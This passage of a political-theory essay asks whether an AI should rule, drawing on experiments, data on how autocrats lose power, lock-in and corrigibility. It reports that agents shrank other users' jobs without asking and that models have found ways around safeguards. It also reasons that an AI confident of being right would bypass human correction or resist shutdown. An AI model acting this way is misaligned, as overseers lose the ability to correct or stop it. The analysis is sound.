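Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could equally decentralize power. Head offices also have unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while much of what a local branch does is already in the franchise manual. If AI gives a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain, the owner may not need the chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. He notes that one could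 use the same logic to predict a new era of democratic capitalism.

Goldfarb's reply depends on many people having access to powerful AI, which he expects if several developers compete and regulators allow open models. An AI ruler would control that access itself. Goldfarb concedes that widespread access would also help people carry out cyberattacks and build weapons, so even a well-meaning ruler might restrict it. Local decision-makers would then lose the tools that let them match the centre.

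### Experiments with AI in charge of sharing

Early experiments gave AI small governing tasks. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had groups of four people play an online investment game. The players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60 per cent. The researchers trained an AI to design a rule for dividing the fund, and rewarded it for winning votes. Real players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a further game for money. The AI's rule won majorities against several standard ones, including equal shares. It rewarded people for the proportion of their own money they put in, so poorer players could do well. It gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

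In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues built a simulated economy in which AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while another AI set income tax. Its taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a leading economist's formula on a combined measure of equality and productivity. The workers learned to cut their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes. Neither experiment is much evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Both also avoided the problem of finding out what people want, since Zheng's programmers decided what the workers wanted, and Koster's players could vote against a rule they disliked.

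Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested current models on something closer to Lange's problem. Several people needed the same limited resource, and either one AI agent served them all or each person had a separate agent. The researchers used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had computing jobs to run overnight on a shared budget. In one of these scenarios the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and the budget covered 100 million. In another, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic, and an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment and find that person a new one. The third was a queue of software changes that could not all go in before a release. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, where the agents could message each other:

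| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

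In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one member's special request about twice as often as a team did.

Separate agents failed for several reasons. Many never acted when there was a computing budget. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents also often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Lack of information explains only some of the failures. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5's team failed such a patient, one agent had all the facts by the end.

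The researchers addressed these problems with rules and roles. In the clinic, they told each agent not to put off urgent patients, to use information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. For the computing budget, they added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Each person kept a separate agent, and most of these teams then did better than the single agent. The leader for the computing budget was still a kind of central authority, but the clinic needed only shared instructions.

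The results support central coordination over separate agents acting independently, as does Bostrom's argument for a singleton. They provide little evidence about Hayek's objection, because the single agent received every user's request directly and so already had the knowledge that Hayek thought a planner could never collect. The agents also had no market in which someone with an unimportant job could sell a share of the budget to someone with an urgent one. The study therefore compared a planner with a group that had neither a plan nor prices. It also fixed the value of every job beforehand, whereas in politics people disagree about those values. Even with these advantages, the single agent missed more than a third of the achievable value on the computing task.

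Coordination does not always need someone in charge. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same record of past results and tended to choose the same option. Groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group was also given a different number, but was only 5.1 when all nine were given the same number. Different numbers helped a Gemini model even more, but did not help Anthropic's Haiku. An AI ruler made of copies would often face this problem, but in some cases it could easily fix it without putting one copy in charge of the rest.

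### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI assistant called Diella the title of minister and appointed it to oversee public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid independently and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". An AI seems well suited to this task because it has no family who could profit from a contract.

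Diella was never an AI ruler, even in procurement. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for it, the Tirana Times reported. A year later, Diella was still not running procurement. When Rama presented a new purchasing system in 2026, he announced that work on it was ready to begin and that Diella was being prepared for a part in every stage. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the system, adds that humans will still make the decisions. Albania has therefore produced no evidence yet on whether an AI awards contracts better than officials do.

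Even if an AI cannot take bribes, people who can change its instructions could still corrupt its decisions. The state agency AKSHI developed Diella, Albania's AI minister. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused the agency's director and deputy director of working with criminals to control tenders, according to the Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the accusations also include taking kickbacks. These are accusations, not convictions, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Diella.

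Rama also credited ordinary reform with cutting the share of contracts that Albania awarded by direct negotiation, without a public call for bids, from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. He was praising his own record, and a public call for bids can still be rigged, as allegedly happened in the AKSHI case. If the figures are roughly right, new laws and procedures sharply reduced direct negotiation before any AI was ready to help.

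### Tasks with answers and tasks without

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose results somebody can check. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by having a large number of agents work together. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones.

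For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models open-ended tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a ruler that nobody could overrule.

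Governing includes both kinds of task. An official can check within weeks whether a harvest forecast was right, or whether two companies bidding for a road have the same owner. An AI can practise such tasks on millions of past cases, and would probably overtake civil servants at them before long. The decision to build the road is harder to check, because the benefits arrive over twenty years, mixed with the effects of other changes, and people disagree about whether shorter journeys were worth the loss of a meadow.

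Many open-ended decisions contain a part that can be checked. Once somebody has decided how to weigh a child's life against several extra years for an old patient, a computer can assign hospital beds accordingly. Anyone can verify that it followed those weights, but the choice of weights can't be verified in the same way. Developers can also reward an AI automatically for checkable work, so an AI ruler might be far better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one.

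The gap that Epoch AI measured may not last. Experts can usually recognise good research, which gives developers something to train towards, and a score of 82 per cent is already close to the standard. Models could improve in the same way at drafting laws, negotiating treaties and much else that governments do. A better model would also predict the road's effects more accurately, but its makers would still have to wait years to find out whether the predictions were right, and some people would not know how much they would miss the meadow until it was gone.

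## Removing a ruler and correcting mistakes

Every government makes mistakes that nobody foresaw, so it matters how soon people can reverse them. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was the central problem of politics. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) wrote that thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, and that Plato's answer was the best person available. Popper wanted to ask instead how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

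People who have lived under a government have felt its effects, which gives them some basis for judging it. Popper did not claim that voters choose well, or even that the majority is usually right. People who hope for an AI ruler are answering Plato's question of who should rule. Even if an AI were a better candidate than any Plato imagined, they would still have no way to remove it.

Popper also thought that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule that lets people dismiss their government. By that standard, people should not hand power to an irremovable AI even if nearly all of them vote for it.

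### How autocrats lose power

Few autocrats leave the way Popper wanted. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding the many who died naturally in office or left by constitutional procedure. Of the 303 whose fate was clear, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein, who found that coups account for about a third of all exits.

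Insiders can rarely remove a dictator who has already broken their power. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, who lost power to a foreign invasion, Muammar Gaddafi, who lost it to a popular uprising, and Stalin, who lost it to a stroke. An AI that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies and could not have a stroke. An uprising would also be harder. Ceaușescu fell after Romania's army refused to go on using force against the crowds, but an AI's robots might never refuse.

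When a dictator dies of natural causes in office, the regime usually survives, and coups are rare. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die* (2016), Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent after other changes of leader. Coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years when a leader died, compared with 32 per cent when leaders left in other ways. When the leader died, 22 per cent of regimes where power rested on one person collapsed, compared with 6 per cent of institutionalised ones.

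Succession used to be more dangerous. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied European monarchies between 1000 and 1799 and found that civil war was more likely after a king died of natural causes. The risk was lower where the eldest son automatically inherited, since everyone knew who would take the throne.

### China after Mao

A regime can outlast its leader and change course. After China's famine of 1959 to 1961, Mao's colleagues loosened the commune system and farming recovered, but Mao purged many of them in the Cultural Revolution. He died in September 1976, and within a month other leaders had arrested his closest radical allies.

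Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold all of Mao's policy decisions and follow all his instructions. But Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, had outmanoeuvred Hua by the end of 1978. That December the party also cleared the name of Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who had warned of famine in 1959 and later died in disgrace. Families took over farming from the communes, and the grain harvest grew by about a third between 1978 and 1984.

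The Communist Party governed throughout, so a study of regime survival would record no change in China. The correction still took nineteen years from Peng's warning, and it depended on people with different ideas outliving Mao. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung's son kept his father's system after 1994, even through a famine. A ruler's death gives a country a chance to correct its mistakes but doesn't ensure that it will.

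### Growth under long-serving rulers

Rulers also seem to get worse the longer they stay. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. For each extra year a ruler had been in office, annual growth was 0.13 percentage points lower, so after twenty years it was 2.6 points lower. If the ruler caused this decline, income after twenty years would be about 22 per cent lower than if growth had stayed at its first-year rate. Under five rulers who served four years each, it would be only about 4 per cent lower.

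Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that ageing dictators care less about the future and hear less of the truth. Their journal version, *The dictator effect* (2014), adds the "winner effect", in which holding power changes a person's character. They found no clear decline in growth in oil producers, where the price of oil may matter more than the ruler, or in countries with a long history as states. The decline was about twice as steep in single-party regimes as in monarchies, which is surprising because other studies suggest that parties help growth. Some of the decline may have little to do with the rulers, because an early boom helps a ruler survive and booms tend to fade whoever is in charge.

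In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011) looked at age instead. In their model, a dictator invests less in the future when he is more likely to die or lose power soon, and growth slows. They tested this in 116 countries, controlling for lasting differences between dictators so that a bad one who happened to be old would not distort the result. Growth fell as dictators' time horizons shrank. Age and tenure are hard to separate because a ruler grows a year older with every year in office, but they report that the result held after controlling for tenure.

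If old rulers hold growth back, growth should rise when they die. An early draft by the economists Jones and Olken (2003) reported that growth improved substantially after autocrats died. The abstract of their 2005 article claims only that leaders matter for growth, especially in autocracies, so the evidence for an average improvement is weak.

An AI ruler would not grow old, and success need not change its character, so it would escape some of these causes of decline, though it might still be reluctant to change course. *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman, 2012) found that leaders become more conservative the longer they rule. Countries that get richer tend to become more democratic within 10 to 20 years, but usually only after the leader in office has gone. In the short run, growth helps that leader stay in power. An AI that made people rich and never left might block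 the reforms that usually come under a successor.

### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose a bad ruler lowers a country's annual growth rate by 2 percentage points. Income would then be lower than it would otherwise have been by about 8 per cent after 4 years, about 33 per cent after 20 years, and about 87 per cent after 100 years.

Duration also affects how big a risk is worth taking. Suppose a good ruler adds g points of growth a year, compared with an ordinary government, and stays for H years. A bad one subtracts l points a year until people remove it after T years, when an ordinary government returns. If we add up the points gained and lost, the gamble breaks even when the chance of a bad ruler is

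p = gH/(gH + lT)

With g = 1, H = 20 and l = 2, if people can remove a bad ruler after 4 years, the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of getting one is below 71 per cent. If they must keep a bad ruler for all 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. If a bad ruler does 20 points of damage a year, as one who started a ruinous war might, the limit is 20 per cent with removal after 4 years and just under 5 per cent without it.

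This overstates the benefit of elections, because voters also dismiss good rulers. Suppose that at each four-yearly election they dismiss a bad ruler 60 per cent of the time and a good one 30 per cent of the time. Over twenty years, a bad ruler would last 6.6 years on average and a good one 11.1. The advantage of an irremovable ruler is that a good one would stay for the full twenty years. In this example, if a bad ruler does 2 points of harm a year, the irremovable ruler is the better choice as long as its chance of being bad is below about 25 per cent. If a bad ruler does 20 points of harm a year, that chance must be below about 3 per cent.

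The limit on acceptable risk falls as the possible harm grows, and a bad AI ruler could do more harm than any king. If it could cause human extinction or permanent oppression, twenty years of slightly faster growth would justify only a tiny risk. An advocate of an AI ruler could accept this calculation, but would have to argue that good testing would bring the risk below that lower limit.

### What people would gain and lose

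A ruler that never died would end succession struggles. This benefit would be smaller today than in medieval Europe, since most autocracies now survive a leader's death without a coup. The ability to plan over centuries might matter more. Elected governments have little reason to maintain a dam that would otherwise fail in sixty years, or to finish a storage site for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years. An AI that expected to still be ruling in sixty years would have a reason to repair the dam.

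In exchange, people would lose the chance of change that comes with a ruler's death, and probably the chance to revolt. If the AI ruled the whole world, they would also have no other countries to compare it with. Timothy Besley and Anne Case found in 1995 that American governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had raised taxes too. Voters seem to compare their state with its neighbours to judge whether a tax rise is their governor's fault. North Koreans who learn how people live in South Korea know that their poverty has little to do with Korean soil or culture. Chinese officials who toured Western Europe and Japan in 1978 came home shocked at how far behind China had fallen, which strengthened the case for reform.

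A world ruler could replace some of this by letting a few regions govern themselves and publishing the results. It could even assign policies to regions at random, which would give better evidence than history does. But it would choose which regions governed themselves, and it could end the experiment if they did better without it.

One drawback of keeping rival states is that they may race each other to build dangerous technology. Bostrom's singleton would stop such races by force, but that may not be necessary. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to the hare he could catch alone, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. If the AI race is like this, companies and governments need proof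 that their rivals are slowing down too, and inspectors whom everyone trusts could provide it. Proof won't be enough if one side would rather win the race than have everyone slow down.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that values or rulers can no longer be changed. The web page *What is lock in* gives physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which an AI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable.

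Past rulers who wanted their values to last forever failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or outsiders conquered them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these obstacles. A ruler could store its goals digitally in many places and repair any copy that differed from the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the chance that most of nine copies are wrong there is about one in 80 million. AI officials could carry out the goals without ageing. If they disagreed about what the goals meant, they could restart an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask it. If the system also controlled all the world's weapons, nobody inside it could overthrow it.

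Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such institutions could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is technically possible, not that it will happen. Holden Karnofsky argues that this century may be the most important in history, partly because of lock-in, but he lists lock-in among the argument's weakest points. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. Even if an AI preserved its goals perfectly, they could be hard to apply in circumstances its makers never imagined. But lock-in would matter even if it lasted only two centuries, because bad values would then persist for longer than any dictator has ruled.

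Comparing copies removes errors made in copying, but not errors in the original. The philosopher William MacAskill worries about this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Slavery was normal in much of the world for thousands of years, and thoughtful people defended it. If some ancient empire had been able to lock in its values, slavery might never have ended. MacAskill thinks we probably hold some beliefs that later generations would find just as appalling, and that we should keep our options open until we know more.

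Abolition came about partly because enslaved people rebelled and described what slavery was like, and because campaigners could argue in public and point to places that had already ended it. One ruler with fixed values could close off all these routes to reform. Free societies might lose some of them too, if AI becomes so persuasive that public argument stops favouring the better case. A wise ruler might protect honest debate better than competing companies would, but only if it wanted people to change its mind, and a ruler that was sure of its values would see little reason to want that.

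### Limited terms

Appointing the AI for a fixed term, say five years, is the obvious remedy, but human rulers have often tried to stay past such limits. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for centuries they gave the power back. Then Sulla and Julius Caesar, who both had loyal armies, took the office without a time limit. More recently, Papaioannou and van Zanden note, Uganda's constitution limited presidents to two terms, but Yoweri Museveni, whom Bill Clinton had praised as one of a new generation of leaders, stayed longer. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in 2020 that at least a third of the presidents who reached the end of their final term since 2000 tried to stay on. Widespread popular resistance usually stopped those who failed, and courts seldom did.

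A limited term would reduce T in the formula, so it would help even if nobody noticed the AI's mistakes. But somebody must be able to enforce it against an AI that tries to stay in power, and popular resistance may not work against a ruler that commands all the police. The next ruler must also be really different. Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's term limit in 2008 by becoming prime minister under an ally, and returned as president four years later. If an AI designed its own successor, the change of ruler might make as little difference.

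An AI with a limited term is a ruler only during that term, and only if nobody can overturn its decisions. If people could overturn them, they would not need to wait for a five-year term to end before correcting its mistakes.

### A human veto

People could also keep a veto over the AI's decisions or a switch to turn it off. Either would work well against visible mistakes, such as an order to close every school, but less well against problems people might not notice for years, such as a slow decline in soil quality or a biased forecast.

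A veto can also fall out of use while remaining legal. British monarchs can still refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. If an AI had given good advice for thirty years, a minister who overruled it would need a good explanation, and might no longer have staff who could write one. Switching the AI off would be harder still once hospitals and power stations depended on it. The AI might also resist being switched off, since Landemore and Tang report that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments.

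Even regular elections might not help if every government relied on the same AI, because voters could keep replacing ministers and still get the same policies. Popper complained that it is difficult or impossible to hold civil servants accountable for what they do. Many of them also stay on when ministers leave, and an AI that drafted policy for all parties would be in a similar position.

An AI that people can really overrule is not an AI ruler, but if their veto exists only on paper, it already is one.

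### An AI that wants to be corrected

A veto would be more secure if the AI itself wanted people to have one. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this can happen when an AI wants what people want but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks a policy has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. If it goes ahead alone, the expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If it lets people decide, and they always stop a harmful policy but also wrongly stop one good policy in twenty, the expected value is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the AI has a reason to keep the off-switch working.

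Now suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that the policy is good. By its own estimate, going ahead alone is worth 9.94 and letting people decide is worth 9.49, so an AI that cares about the results would prefer to bypass them. If its confidence is justified, this does no harm, but if the AI is wrong, it will ignore the people who could have stopped it.

Developers might therefore train an AI to accept correction however sure it is that it is right, a property researchers call corrigibility. People could still replace such an AI if it were wrong about nearly everything else, so its developers would need to get only this one trait exactly right. But corrigibility is hard to define. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined an AI designed not to care whether it was shut down, and found that it would have no reason to keep its off-switch working. A corrigible AI would also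 obey whoever can correct it, which could make that person a dictator.

Such an AI is a powerful official rather than a ruler if people could overrule it even against its will. If they can overrule it only because it lets them, it resembles an absolute king who has promised to obey parliament. People would be safe as long as the promise held, but the AI's training might have gone wrong without anyone noticing, or the effects of that training might be lost when the AI next redesigns itself.

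### An AI that only keeps order

Alexander's Night Watchman would prevent violence and leave everything else to people. They could still vote out governments, try new policies and learn from each other's failures, so they could correct most mistakes. Of the remedies that leave the AI with the final say over something, this one keeps the most of what Popper wanted.

Almost all the dictators in Svolik's count lost power through force or the fear of it. An AI that prevented all violence would prevent coups and uprisings too, and so would protect the worst human governments from their own people. It could avoid this by making every country hold free elections, or by allowing revolts against governments that deserve them, but then it would be judging which governments are acceptable. It would also have to decide whether a blockade is violence, and whether a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses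 is a threat to peace. Nobody could appeal against its decisions, so it would still be an AI ruler in these matters.

### Whether a good AI would correct itself

Defenders of an AI ruler can reply that a good one would not need these remedies, because an AI that cared about people would look for its own mistakes and fix them. It might do this more honestly than a politician, who loses votes by admitting an error, or a dictator, who may lose his life. It could compare every forecast with what happened and reopen old decisions without embarrassment.

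This is a good argument about mistakes that events expose. If the AI expects a bridge to stand and it falls down, the AI learns that it was wrong. But there may be no such event to show the AI that its values are wrong. An AI that gave too little weight to privacy would review its surveillance programme, count the crimes it had prevented and conclude that the programme was a success, because it would be judging the programme by the same mistaken values. Asking its own copies for a second opinion would be much like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

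Humans, too, can correct their moral judgement only by using that same judgement. But there are billions of people with differing judgements, and those hurt by a policy usually notice the harm before its designers do. A good AI ruler would surely listen to the people it hurts, but if it had undervalued their complaints to begin with, listening would change little unless they could also overrule it.

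A good AI might give people the power to remove it, but it would then no longer be an AI ruler. It might also refuse, arguing that people would replace it with something worse. That could be true, but a bad AI would say the same, and by then people would have no safe way to tell which kind they had.
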